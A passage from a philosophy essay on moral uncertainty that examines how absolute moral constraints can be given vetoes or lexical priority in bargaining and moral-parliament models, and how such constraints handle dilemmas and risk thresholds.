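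Other constraint theories should stay in the product. Once the forbidden options are removed, a lexical theory can bargain in the Nash model, which it could not otherwise enter. It scores every permitted option with a pair whose first number is zero, so it can bargain with the second number alone, the good done. If it scores the repair at (0, 10) and doing nothing at (0, 0), its gain is 10. Removing the violations also deals with the continuity problem, which arose only because a lottery could mix a violation with permitted outcomes.

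### Letting delegates block a motion

The third construction belongs to the moral parliament. Newberry and Ord show that one can describe several rules for moral uncertainty as parliaments with different procedures. My Favourite Theory, for instance, gives absolute power to the largest party, and expected choiceworthiness is a parliament whose delegates score every option honestly and make no deals. Their own version has no blocking rule, but it is easy to add one:

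1. Someone proposes a motion with a set of options.
2. The delegates of each constraint theory may block any option that would break one of its absolute constraints.
3. The delegates bargain and vote on the remaining options, and if none remains, the agent takes the default option.

Kira's Dinner shows how such a block can affect the rest of the vote. No Pork's twenty delegates, out of a hundred, block the pork pie. Human Welfare's forty delegates then turn to their second choice, the linguine with clams, which Vertebrate Welfare's thirty already favour. The linguine has seventy votes before any deals, and the lentil curry could get at most thirty unless some of the seventy change sides. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win when there is no veto. With a veto on the pork pie, the linguine might win instead, which would be worse for the clams.

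The rule's effect also depends on when delegates announce their blocks. If they must do so before the bargaining starts, as in the steps above, the rule works like the first construction. If they can wait until after the vote, the other delegates have a reason to offer them something for not blocking.

The blocking rule also has to lie outside the parliament's power, because a majority that could repeal the rule could remove the veto. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one participant describes two workshops on a related problem. In the workshops' scenario, an AI guided by a parliament of value systems is designing its successor, and a majority might vote to leave the other value systems out. The workshops found no voting system that reliably prevented this.

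### Selling a veto

If theories can compensate one another, a theory with a veto can trade its consent for a share of the gains. Suppose a project would produce a gain of 100 units, which could be money or influence over later decisions, and two theories can divide the units as they like. Each theory's score rises by one for every unit it receives, and both get zero if there is no agreement. One of the theories has 5% credence and can block the project.

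If this theory receives x, the Nash solution with credences as exponents maximises

x^0.05 × (100 − x)^0.95.

The same calculation as for the trolley lottery gives x = 5. If the theories have equal weights, the solution maximises x × (100 − x), so x = 50. The choice of weights therefore determines whether a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false receives 5% of the gain or 50%.

Kaczmarek and colleagues weight the theories equally, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight them by credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues say this difference is unimportant for their purposes, since credence enters their model through the representatives' shares. But here both theories get zero without an agreement, so with equal weights credence would have no influence. A participant in the LessWrong discussion sensibly suggests that theories should have equal bargaining power if the bargain starts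 from a credence-weighted mixture of what they want, but that theories with more credence should have more power if it starts from a neutral point. A blocked project is a neutral starting point, so this principle favours credence weights and a payment of 5.

Whether a constraint theory's delegates would consent to a violation in exchange for something else depends on why the theory prohibits it. Suppose the utilitarian delegates want the agent to push George, and offer in return to spend the agent's savings on a programme that would prevent two murders. Delegates for a theory that aims to minimise violations, like Nozick's utilitarianism of rights, would accept, but delegates for a theory with a side constraint would refuse, since other people would commit the two murders.

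The same difference appears when all the violations are the agent's own. One participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that a deontologist who never lies would not lie even to avoid being forced to tell ten lies later. Another proposes scoring one lie as infinitely bad and ten lies as infinitely worse. Someone who followed those scores would tell one lie to avoid ten, so the scores represent a different theory, one that would give up its constraint in a bargain if that prevented more violations.

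A constraint can also rest on consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that some consequentialists judge rules by their results and judge acts by those rules. They argue that their view therefore does not license killing an innocent person to bring about a better outcome. Such a theory's delegates would presumably sell their veto only if a rule allowing sales would have better results than one forbidding them.

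Having a veto also removes one reason for a theory's delegates to trade it away. If they want to minimise the agent's own violations and will still have their veto tomorrow, they don't need to allow one violation today in return for the utilitarian delegates' promise to give up two that they wanted tomorrow, because they can block all three. They have a reason to trade only when they could not block the other violations, perhaps because other people would commit them or because the agent will have lost confidence in the theory by then.

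### Threats

Delegates with a veto might also demand concessions for allowing something they don't object to. If the constraint theory's delegates could block any motion, they could hold up the repair of the well until the utilitarian delegates gave them something. Bostrom recognised this danger, writing in a comment reproduced in the LessWrong discussion that he and Ord wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates but had no full specification of the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, raised a similar worry there. As another participant describes it, delegates could threaten to vote against something important, and the others would be desperate to trade for their votes unless the voting rule protected them from a lone hold-out. A veto removes that protection by letting one theory's delegates block a motion alone.

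One way to make Bostrom's ban more precise is to ask whether the theory would still block the option if it could get nothing in return. The constraint theory would not block repairing the well, so blocking the repair to win concessions is a threat. It would block pushing George even then, so agreeing to the push in return for concessions is a trade. A rule that lets delegates block only what their theory forbids therefore prevents the threat but still permits the trade.

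Without a veto, constraint theories are also easy to threaten, because some outcomes are so bad by their standards. In the example with the gain of 100, suppose that the 5% theory has no veto and can make payments as well as receive them. The other theory's delegates announce that, without an agreement, the agent will commit a violation that the 5% theory scores at −40 and that makes no difference to their own theory. An agreement is now worth 140 in total, the gain of 100 plus the 40 that the 5% theory avoids losing. With credence weights, the 5% theory gets 5% of 140, or 7, on top of its disagreement score of −40. It ends up at −33, so instead of receiving 5 it pays 33. A veto would make the threat empty, since the theory could block the violation.

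One of two proposals in the LessWrong discussion for limiting such behaviour is to replace delegates who reason strategically with a fixed procedure for accepting deals. Striking out forbidden options before the bargain is one such procedure, and it means a constraint theory cannot use blocking as a threat.

The other proposal is for deontological delegates to always vote for the option their theory considers right, whatever other delegates offer them. The participant who suggests this notes that a deontological theory with more than half the credence would then control every decision, but thinks the idea could be reasonable if no such theory has a majority. However, refusing to bargain gives a minority theory little protection, since George still dies if ten delegates vote against pushing him and ninety vote for it.

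Having delegates refuse all offers could even make matters worse. In Jenny's case, delegates for a common-sense theory with 10% credence could prevent the killing by conceding the donation. If they could not concede anything, they would lose on both the killing and the donation. The proposal also assumes that a theory has one right option in each decision, whereas a constraint theory often permits many. Delegates who refuse all offers can reliably protect a constraint only if they can also block what it forbids.

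### Vetoes that nobody can sell

Lawyers face a similar question about legal rights. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, as in an ordinary house sale. Under a liability rule, others may take it without the holder's consent if they pay a price set by someone else, such as a court. This happens when a government compulsorily buys a house to build a road. If an entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it. Many countries treat the right to vote this way.

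| Rule for the veto | When the agent may push George |
|---|---|
| Property rule | If the constraint theory's delegates accept an offer |
| Liability rule | If the other theories pay a fixed price, even if the delegates object |
| Inalienability | Never |

A finite penalty for violations under expected choiceworthiness resembles a liability rule, because the constraint gives way once the benefits outweigh the penalty. Removing the push from the options before bargaining begins makes the veto inalienable, because the push is no longer open to negotiation. The other two constructions allow the veto to be traded away unless the agent adds a rule against it.

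The delegates of a theory with a strict side constraint would never sell their veto, so in principle it makes no difference whether the veto is saleable. But it can matter when the agent fits the theory into the Nash model by using a finite number as a substitute score for a violation. Any finite score implies that a large enough gain could compensate for the violation, so the delegates might accept an offer that the theory itself would reject. An inalienable veto prevents this mistake.

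Inalienability can disadvantage other theories. Suppose the agent has credence only in utilitarianism and the theory that minimises violations, and both favour pushing George in return for the programme that prevents two murders. If the agent rules out the push first, neither theory can propose the deal. To avoid this, the agent can combine the acts into complete packages before ruling anything out, then check whether any theory with a veto forbids the package as a whole. The theory that minimises violations permits this package, but a theory with a side constraint against killing still forbids it.

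One of Calabresi and Melamed's reasons for making an entitlement inalienable is that selling it can harm third parties in ways nobody can measure objectively. Selling consent to push George would be such a sale, because the buyer and seller would be theories in the agent's deliberation and the person harmed would be George. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' description of the case, the theory forbids the push because George has not waived his right against bodily harm. George could waive that right, but the theory's delegates cannot do it for him.

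## Does a veto give rights lexical priority?

A veto gives rights lexical priority in the simplest decisions. Striking out the options that a constraint theory forbids and then bargaining over the rest selects the same option as a lexical rule that puts compliance first and the bargain second. This holds if only one theory has a veto, every option has a certain outcome, at least one option complies, and compliance is a yes-or-no matter. Many decisions fail one of these conditions, and the two methods can then select different options.

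### The equivalence

Suppose the official facing the mob can punish the innocent man, call in troops, or promise an inquiry, and that these options have Nash products of 9, 6 and 4. The veto removes the first option, and bargaining over the other two selects calling in troops. The lexical rule scores the three options (−1, 9), (0, 6) and (0, 4). It also selects calling in troops, because (0, 6) ranks highest.

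In the general proof, each option again has a pair of scores (x, y), but y is now the option's score in the bargain, such as its Nash product measured from a fixed disagreement point.

1. The veto removes every option whose x is −1. At least one option remains, and the bargain picks the remaining option with the highest y.
2. The lexical rule looks for the highest x. Since at least one option complies, the highest x is 0, and the options that reach it are exactly those the veto left in place.
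3. Among these options the lexical rule picks the one with the highest y, which is the one the bargain picked.

Credence affects only y, so it doesn't change the priority a veto gives. The proof also covers lotteries between compliant options, but a lottery with some chance of a violation needs separate treatment because it is unclear whether it complies.

A veto is a filter that discards some options before anyone compares the rest. A lexical rule can work this way too, or it can merge its two tests into one ranking and pick whatever comes top. Houy and Tadenuma (2007), in *Lexicographic Compositions of Multiple Criteria for Decision Making*, show that the two procedures can give different answers. In their example, option x beats z on the first test, z beats y on the second, and the tests compare no other pairs. The merged ranking selects only x, since z beats y. The filter discards z on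 the first test, so nothing beats y on the second, and both x and y survive.

The difference arises because the first test does not compare y with anything. Any two options can be compared on compliance, since either they tie or one complies and the other does not. Houy and Tadenuma also prove that when the first test is complete and consistent in this way, and the second is free of cycles in a suitably strong sense, the merged ranking has no cycles. The agent can then split a long list of options into shortlists, choose from each, and compare the winners without changing the result.

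### Can a ranking express a constraint?

Moral philosophers have debated a more general form of this question under the name "consequentializing". To consequentialize a theory is to rank outcomes so that an act is right according to the theory exactly when no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. James Dreier's 1993 method is to treat whatever matters in the theory as part of the outcome, so that a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the theory forbids promise-breaking absolutely, he gives it "a lexically prior negative weight". Portmore's *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) argued that any plausible theory can be rewritten in this way.

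Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that there are limits. A theory amounts to maximising a single complete ranking of outcomes if and only if it meets three conditions:

- agent neutrality, which means that the right choice from a set of outcomes does not depend on who is choosing;
- no moral dilemmas, which means that every choice includes at least one right option;
- dominance, which means that if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is never right when the first is available.

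Side constraints fail agent neutrality. Given a choice between an outcome in which only you violate a right and one in which only I do, I should choose the first and you should choose the second. Some philosophers disagree, including Dougherty (2011), who argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that there are agent-neutral versions of deontology. But failing agent neutrality does not undermine the equivalence, because moral bargaining concerns what one agent should do, and x can record only that agent's violations. Brown's proof constructs the ranking for a single agent from the other two conditions, and uses agent neutrality only to extend it to everyone else.

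Many absolute constraints satisfy dominance, since an act counts as murder whatever else the agent could have done. But some prohibitions depend on the alternatives. A theory might let you kill an attacker only if nothing less would stop the attack, and always let you submit. If you can kill, submit, or stop the attack by wounding the attacker, killing is wrong and submitting is permissible. If you can only kill or submit, both are permissible. No fixed ranking of the three outcomes gives both verdicts, because killing would have to rank below submitting in the first choice and level with it in the second. A veto can give both, because which options the theory vetoes can depend on what else is available. A lexical rule can do the same by recalculating x for each decision, but then no single ranking determines all the agent's choices.

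Other critics object that even an accurate ranking gives the wrong explanation of why acts are wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* recounts, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking promises is wrong, not the other way round. This objection matters less for bargaining, where the ranking is only a tool. Seth Lazar likewise rewrites a deontological theory as a ranking only to apply decision theory to it.

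### When every option breaks a constraint

The condition about moral dilemmas is more problematic. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which the agent does something morally wrong whatever she does. Brown points out that absolutist theories create such situations if the rights they recognise can conflict.

In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen describes a man who has promised to phone his wife at exactly five o'clock and forgetfully promised to phone a friend at the same time. Suppose a theory with a veto absolutely forbids breaking promises, and suppose that if he phones neither, he will help a neighbour instead. The bargaining scores below are invented.

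| Option | Promises broken | Score in the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Phone his wife | 1 | 5 |
| Phone his friend | 1 | 3 |
| Phone neither | 2 | 8 |

The veto removes all three options. A lexical rule that counts violations ranks the two phone calls equally and uses the bargain to choose between them, so he phones his wife. If the rule instead scores options only on whether they comply, all three tie at −1 and the bargain decides among them, so he phones neither and breaks both promises.

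A yes-or-no lexical rule therefore gives no protection when rights conflict, while counting violations gives some. When at least one option complies, the two versions agree, because a compliant option has zero violations, the fewest possible. Houy and Tadenuma describe a similar pair of tests for dividing goods fairly. One is whether anyone envies another person's share, and the other is how many instances of envy there are.

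Counting violations requires the theory to compare them, which an absolutist might refuse to do. Suppose a theory holds that one lie is less wrong than two but does not compare lies with broken promises. The agent must tell one lie, tell two lies or break a promise, and the bargain ranks two lies first, the broken promise second and one lie last. In a merged ranking, one lie beats two lies according to the theory, while two lies beat the broken promise and the broken promise beats one lie according to the bargain. Every option loses to another, so the ranking has no best option. A filter that discards only violations with a less wrong alternative would remove the two lies, and the bargain would then choose the broken promise.

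Philosophers have also tried to build rankings that forbid every option, as the veto does in the phone case. Martin Peterson suggests a cycle in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, so that each act is wrong. This needs at least three options, unless two options can each outrank the other. Another suggestion is to leave the outcomes unranked and treat unranked options as wrong. Suikkanen objects that this produces too many dilemmas. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon tells you that if you do, she will suffer twenty years of excruciating pain. If keeping promises and avoiding harm were incomparable, you would be in a dilemma, but intuitively you are not.

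Dreier considers theories that contain dilemmas implausible, and Brown agrees. But someone who accepts such a theory still needs to know what to do. In *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, Talbot (2020) argues that formal ethics should attend to degrees of wrongness and to contrary-to-duty obligations, which tell people what to do if they are going to do something wrong anyway. A lexical rule that counts violations gives this guidance, but a veto gives it only if the agent adds a rule for cases where every option is vetoed.

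### Several vetoes

When more than one theory has a veto, an option must satisfy all of them. Suppose you have promised to keep a friend's address secret, and your employer demands it. You can keep your job by giving either the true address or a false one, or you can refuse to answer and lose it. If one theory absolutely forbids lying and another absolutely forbids breaking promises, the first vetoes the false address and the second vetoes the true one. You must then refuse, although neither theory alone requires that.

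A lexical rule gives the same answer as the vetoes if it checks the options against each theory in turn. Ruling out lies leaves two options, giving the true address and refusing. Ruling out broken promises then leaves only refusing. Reversing the order makes no difference. The vetoes give the prohibitions lexical priority here, but the resulting code is stricter than either theory alone.

The order matters if no option satisfies both theories. Suppose your employer would correctly work out the address from a refusal, so that refusing also breaks your promise. The two vetoes together now remove every option. A lexical rule that tests for lies first rules out giving the false address and leaves the other two options to the bargain, since both break the promise. A rule that tests for broken promises first leaves only the lie. So a lexical rule leaves an option here only because someone has decided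 which theory comes first.

### When credence changes

An absolutist thinks a person has certain rights whatever anyone else believes, but a veto protects those rights only while the agent has enough credence in a theory that recognises them. Suppose an agent gives a veto to any constraint theory with at least 10% credence, and has 12% credence in the theory that forbids pushing George in front of the trolley. George is safe. If the agent then reads a persuasive book and that credence drops to 8%, the theory loses its veto. Under the Nash bargain from the worst outcomes, George's chance of being spared falls from 100% to 8%, although only the agent's beliefs have changed.

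Such shifts are common. Tarsney thinks it likely that anyone who has thought about moral theory for a long time has changed at least one of their initial convictions, and adds that people tend to be overconfident in many kinds of judgment.

The agent could avoid the sudden drop by giving a veto to every constraint theory with credence above zero. Tarsney is sympathetic to the view that rational credence in any moral claim must lie strictly between 0 and 1, unless the claim is a logical truth or falsehood. On that view, no veto would lapse. But almost any act is forbidden by some consistent theory one could invent, and each of these theories would have a veto too, so the agent could do almost nothing without violating some theory's constraint. A usable veto therefore needs a credence threshold above zero, which makes the priority it gives rights conditional on the agent's beliefs. A lexical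 rule has the same weakness if credence determines which theory's constraints come first. It gives rights the firmer priority that absolutists want only if the agent follows it however those credences change.

### The influence of a forbidden option

The proof assumed that the veto and the lexical rule use the same bargaining scores. These scores depend on the disagreement point, which a forbidden option can still affect.

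In a hypothetical case, a mayor must decide what to do with an empty field beside a wood. The mayor has 0.4 credence in a welfare theory, 0.4 in an environmental theory and 0.2 in a theory that only forbids forced evictions. The last theory has a veto but takes no part in the bargain.

| Option | Welfare theory | Environmental theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the field empty | 0 | 0 |
| Build mostly flats, with a few trees | 9 | 3 |
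| Build some flats and plant many trees | 6 | 6 |
| Evict the neighbours, fell the wood and build everywhere | 20 | −10 |

The veto removes the eviction. Since the two bargaining theories have equal credence, multiplying their gains without exponents ranks the remaining options correctly. If the mayor sets the disagreement point at each theory's worst remaining score, it is (0, 0). The plan with many trees has a product of 6 × 6 = 36 and the plan with few trees has 9 × 3 = 27, so the mayor plants many trees. If the mayor sets the point before removing the eviction, it is (0, −10). The products become 6 × 16 = 96 and 9 × 13 = 117, so the mayor plants few trees. No lottery has a higher product in either case.

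So the environmental theory loses half its score because of a threatened eviction that will never happen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that evictions are out of the question. But recalculating the disagreement point after the veto also has a drawback. In the donor example, it strengthened the veto-holding theory's position on matters its prohibition did not cover. A point fixed from outside the bargain, such as leaving the field empty, avoids both effects. Here that point is (0, 0), and the mayor plants many trees.

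### One choice or a whole life

A veto can apply to each act as it comes or to an entire plan. Suppose a theory with a veto absolutely forbids breaking promises, and a courier has promised to return a borrowed van tonight and to make three deliveries with it tomorrow. Keeping the van will break one promise, but returning it will make all three deliveries fail, whatever the courier does tomorrow.

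| | One choice at a time | Whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Return the van tonight, and have no permitted option tomorrow | Both plans blocked |
| Lexical rule that counts violations | Return the van tonight, and break three promises tomorrow | Keep the van, and break one promise |

Brown considers a ranking that compares whole possible worlds by how many rights the agent violates in them. Applied to promises, this ranking would favour the courier keeping the van. A strict side constraint would forbid this, because it rules out breaking a promise now even to avoid breaking more later. A ranking could match that constraint only if it depended on the time of choice as well as on the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several attempts to explain why it might be wrong to break a constraint even to minimise one's own violations.

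The conflict arises only because the courier will face a dilemma tomorrow. If some plan involved no violations, the veto and the lexical rule would both restrict the choice to such plans. But a similar problem arises when an agent could comply later but won't. In an example by Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms and dreadful things if I raise only the left. I am free to raise both, but if I raise the left I will not raise the right. Similarly, someone might be able to make a promise and keep it, but know that they will break it. A veto on what would actually happen rules out making the promise, while a veto on plans does not, because the agent could follow a plan of making the promise and keeping it.

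Someone who believes in side constraints should apply the veto to one choice at a time, but bargaining often works better over many choices, as when Jenny gave up control of a donation to avoid a killing. The agent can do both by bargaining over whole plans and vetoing only those whose first step breaks a constraint. The courier would then return the van and still have no permitted option tomorrow.

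### Should the veto holder also bargain?

Once a theory has removed the options it forbids, it could either take part in the bargain over the rest or stay out. Taking part seems to give it influence twice. With 20% credence, it would have complete control over its prohibitions and a fifth of the influence over everything else, whereas a utilitarian theory with the same credence would have only a fifth of the influence.

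Lexical priority puts compliance with the constraint first, but it does not specify which theories the agent should use to choose among the compliant options. If the agent were certain of the constraint theory, that theory would determine both which options comply and which of those to choose.

Excluding the veto holder from bargaining can distort decisions that have nothing to do with its constraints. Suppose a donor has 0.4 credence in utilitarianism, 0.4 in a theory that agrees with it about charity but absolutely forbids killing, and 0.2 in egoism. The donor has $100 to give away or keep. Each theory's score rises in proportion to the money spent as it recommends, and every theory scores zero if they fail to agree. If all three theories bargain, the two that favour giving have a combined weight of 0.8, and the donor gives $80. If the second theory is excluded because it has a veto, the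 remaining weights are 0.4 and 0.2, and the donor gives about $67. Charity receives about $13 less, even though none of the donor's options involved killing.

A veto holder that also has views about the permitted options should therefore bargain over them with its ordinary weight. The veto then gives it more influence than its credence alone would. Whether this extra influence is justified depends on whether constraint theories should have a special power at all.

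### Where the two rules agree and differ

The lexical rule in this table counts the agent's own violations and then uses the bargain to break ties. Outcomes are certain in every case.

| Case | Veto | Lexical rule | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One veto, and some option complies | Best compliant option in the bargain | Best compliant option in the bargain | Yes |
| One veto, and no option complies | Nothing left | Fewest violations | No |
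| Two vetoes, and some option satisfies both theories | Best option that satisfies both | The same option, whichever theory comes first | Yes |
| Two vetoes, and no option satisfies both theories | Nothing left | Depends on which theory comes first | No |
| Credence in the constraint theory falls below the minimum | Protection lapses | Protection lapses only if the rule also depends on credence | Sometimes |
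| A forbidden option has shifted the disagreement point | May change which permitted option wins | May change it too, if the rule uses the same point | Yes, if both use the same point |
| One violation now would prevent several unavoidable ones later, judged one choice at a time | Comply now, with nothing left later | Comply now, then commit the fewest violations possible | Only for the first choice |
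| One violation now would prevent several unavoidable ones later, judged as whole plans | Nothing left | Commit one violation now | No |

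## What does a veto forbid when the consequences are uncertain?

In most of the cases so far, each option clearly breaks a constraint or clearly complies with it. Real acts are rarely so clear. A driver might hit a child, and a jury might convict an innocent man. A veto therefore needs a rule for how likely a violation must be before the veto removes an option.

That likelihood differs from the agent's credence in the constraint, as two cases from Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) show. In both, I have a ticket to a game this afternoon. In the first, I vaguely remember promising to help a friend paint her house today, but I may never have promised. In the second, I know I promised, but I was in hospital on strong painkillers at the time, and I don't know whether a promise made in that state is binding. I am unsure what happened in the first case, and unsure about morality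 in the second. Here, an act's risk is the probability that it breaks a constraint, supposing the constraint is real, and the agent's credence is the probability that the constraint is real. Most of the debate about risk concerns people who are certain of the constraint.

### Any risk, certainty, or a limit

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) writes that an absolute prohibition could cover every act that risks breaking a constraint, only acts that are certain to break it, or only acts whose risk of breaking it exceeds some limit.

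A veto on any option that risks violating a constraint forbids nearly everything. Whatever I do today, there is some chance that I will break a promise I made years ago and have forgotten. A theory that absolutely forbids breaking promises would then veto all my options, including doing nothing. A theory that forbids punishing the innocent would require closing the criminal courts, since no evidence proves guilt with certainty. But a veto only on options that are certain to violate a constraint would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain.

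A limit avoids both extremes, but any particular figure looks arbitrary. As Tarsney asks, if I may go to the game when there is a 27% chance that this breaks a promise, why would a 28% chance make it strictly forbidden? Another problem arises whatever the figure is.

### The two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier heading down a slope will set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and you can save them only by shooting him. You are certain of a moral theory that requires you to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but forbids you ever to kill an innocent person, even one who endangers others. You cannot tell whether the skier knows what he is doing. If your theory sets a limit on the risk of killing an innocent person, you should shoot when the chance that he is innocent is below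 the limit, and not shoot when it is above.

Now suppose there are two skiers on different paths, each about to kill a different group of ten. To put invented numbers on the case, let the limit be 5%, and let each skier have a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot taken alone is within the limit. If you take both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is

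1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784, or 7.84%.

So you ought to shoot the first skier and you ought to shoot the second, but you must not shoot both. That conflicts with agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both. A different limit would not help, because for any limit t between 0 and 1, two independent risks just below t combine to a risk of nearly 2t − t², which is more than t.

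Jackson and Smith add that a good enough marksman might hit both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a risk of 7.84%, so the limit would forbid it, even though it permits killing the same two people with two bullets. A veto in a moral bargain has the same problem whenever the theories bargain over packages of acts, because a package can exceed the limit even if each act in it falls within it.

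Limiting the constraint to intended harm might make a veto on any risk tolerable. If people can be certain of their own intentions, most acts carry no risk of intending to kill someone. Jackson and Smith doubt that anyone can be that certain. Huemer raises a more serious objection, that the uncertainty is often about something else. In the skier case, you are certain that you intend to kill the skier, but you don't know whether he is innocent. The theory still needs a threshold for how likely his innocence must be before shooting him is forbidden.

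### From prohibitions to lexical priority

Huemer extends the argument to every theory that gives one consideration lexical priority over another, including theories about which outcomes are best. He relies on a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong: if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one act changes the effects of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. The case of the skiers is not excluded, because they are on separate paths and shooting one does not change the effects of shooting the other.

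A theory that gives priority to promoting something has the same problem in reverse. Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would outweigh any gain in lesser goods. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who accepts this view but applies it only to probabilities above a limit. Two struggling artists need $10,000 each, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece with the money is just below the limit. The view's recommendation then depends on whether the donor treats the money as one gift or two. If the donor treats it as two, neither artist's chance reaches the limit, so both gifts should go to the poor instead. But the chance of at least one masterpiece is above the limit, so a single gift of $20,000 should go to the artists.

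Replacing a veto with a lexical rule therefore does not avoid the problem, even though the two often select the same option when outcomes are certain.

### Adding up an agent's risks

Patrick Hawley replied to Jackson and Smith in *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008). As Huemer understands the reply, the limit applies to sequences of acts as well as to single acts. You may shoot the second skier if you spared the first, but not if you shot the first, because the second shot would take your total risk over 5%. This removes the contradiction, since it is no longer true that you ought to shoot each skier whatever you do about the other.

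It works less well for long sequences. Huemer considers a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit. With a limit of 5%, the chance could be at most one in 20,000, a far stricter standard than any real court's. But if every conviction carried that risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction. After that, the court could not convict anyone else, however strong the evidence.

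It is also unclear whose acts count. If other people's acts count, every conviction anywhere makes the next one harder to justify. If only a person's own acts count, a juror who once voted to convict someone with a 4% chance of being innocent needs stronger evidence than a first-time juror on the same jury, so the two could have different duties after hearing the same evidence.

### Limiting the risk to each person

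Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, avoid this by basing the constraint on what each individual is entitled to object to. The limit then applies to the risk each person faces. Each skier can complain only about the 4% chance that he himself is innocent and will be shot. Nobody faces 7.84%, so you may shoot both, with either one bullet or two. The court may also continue, because no defendant faces more than a small risk of wrongful punishment.

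This is the neatest answer to the original case, but it gives bad results when a victim is chosen at random. Huemer sets the limit at 10% and imagines a soldier in a just war who can choose among three tactics. Each would end the war and save many times more people than it killed.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Average number of innocent deaths | Within the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
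| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | About 0.1 | No |
| Bomb a building holding 500 people, who are either all civilians (a 10% chance) or all combatants | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

If the soldier could use only the first or the third tactic, this rule would require him to destroy a city. Adding a second limit, on the chance that anyone is wronged, would prevent this, but it would also forbid shooting both skiers, which brings back the original problem. Even without random victims, two acts that endanger the same person can each stay within the limit but together exceed it. Huemer accepts that such cases are rarer.

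A theory's reason for its constraint affects whether a veto should limit the risk to each person or the total risk across people. A limit for each person is natural if the constraint exists because each person has a claim against being killed. If it exists because the agent must not become a killer, the agent has reason to care about the total.

### Where a limit might come from

Tarsney answers the charge that any limit is arbitrary by using stochastic dominance, a principle for comparing uncertain options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For instance, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2. It is hard to see what reason anyone could have to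 choose the dominated ticket.

In the Petunia case, suppose that if I made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 to me and painting her house is worth 5. If I did promise to paint her house, breaking the promise is worse than anything else that could happen, and keeping it is better than anything else.

| Chance of a result at least this good | Paint, if a promise is 50% likely | Go to the game, if 50% likely | Paint, if 49% likely | Go to the game, if 49% likely |
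|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 5 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Worth 20 | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

At 50%, painting is at least as good in every row and better in two, so it dominates and I must paint. At 49%, going to the game has the better chance of a result worth at least 20, so dominance no longer requires me to paint. Nobody has to pick the 50% limit, because it follows from the structure of the theory. The limit can be lower when other things are uncertain. For example, if my team might lose and spoil the afternoon, I may have to paint at 40%.

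Tarsney acknowledges that a 50% limit is very permissive for serious constraints. Few absolutists would let a judge punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats the limit as a minimum restriction that a theory may supplement with stricter rules, but those rules would not follow from dominance alone.

The argument also depends on treating compliance as better than every ordinary good. That may be true of keeping a promise, but it is less plausible for a prohibition. I comply with the prohibition on murder while I write a shopping list, and that does not seem better than every ordinary good. If only violations are special, and compliance is not, the safe option can never be worth 20, but the risky one still might be. Dominance then requires me to choose the safe option only when the risky one is certain to be a violation, so the limit rises from 50% to 100%. Tarsney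 notes that this changes if the agent is also uncertain about enough other things that affect the value of the options. Either assumption can then be enough to bring the limit close to zero.

### Judging one choice at a time

For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes a view he calls Minimalism. On this view, you compare the risks of the options within each choice, and a combination of choices has no separate risk that could count against it. So if you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both. This fits both the usual idea of a side constraint and a veto that applies to one choice at a time.

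Minimalism treats killing both skiers with one bullet as two choices, provided you could also have shot either one alone. Tarsney compares this to a machine with four buttons. One tells a friend a white lie, another steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity, a third does both, and the last does neither. Pressing one button settles two separate questions. However, if you can only shoot both skiers or neither, you face a single choice with a risk of 7.84%. You may therefore kill both with one bullet only if you could have killed them separately, which Tarsney concedes is very counterintuitive.

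He thinks absolutists have to accept something at least this odd, and he supports this with a series of cases. If someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each do so in unrelated places. It is hard to deny that one person may do the same thing a thousand times over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that has the same effect as all of them. In the next case, there is only the master button. Then the risks are linked so that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent. In the last case, the person also knows the names of those ten. The person is now knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids.

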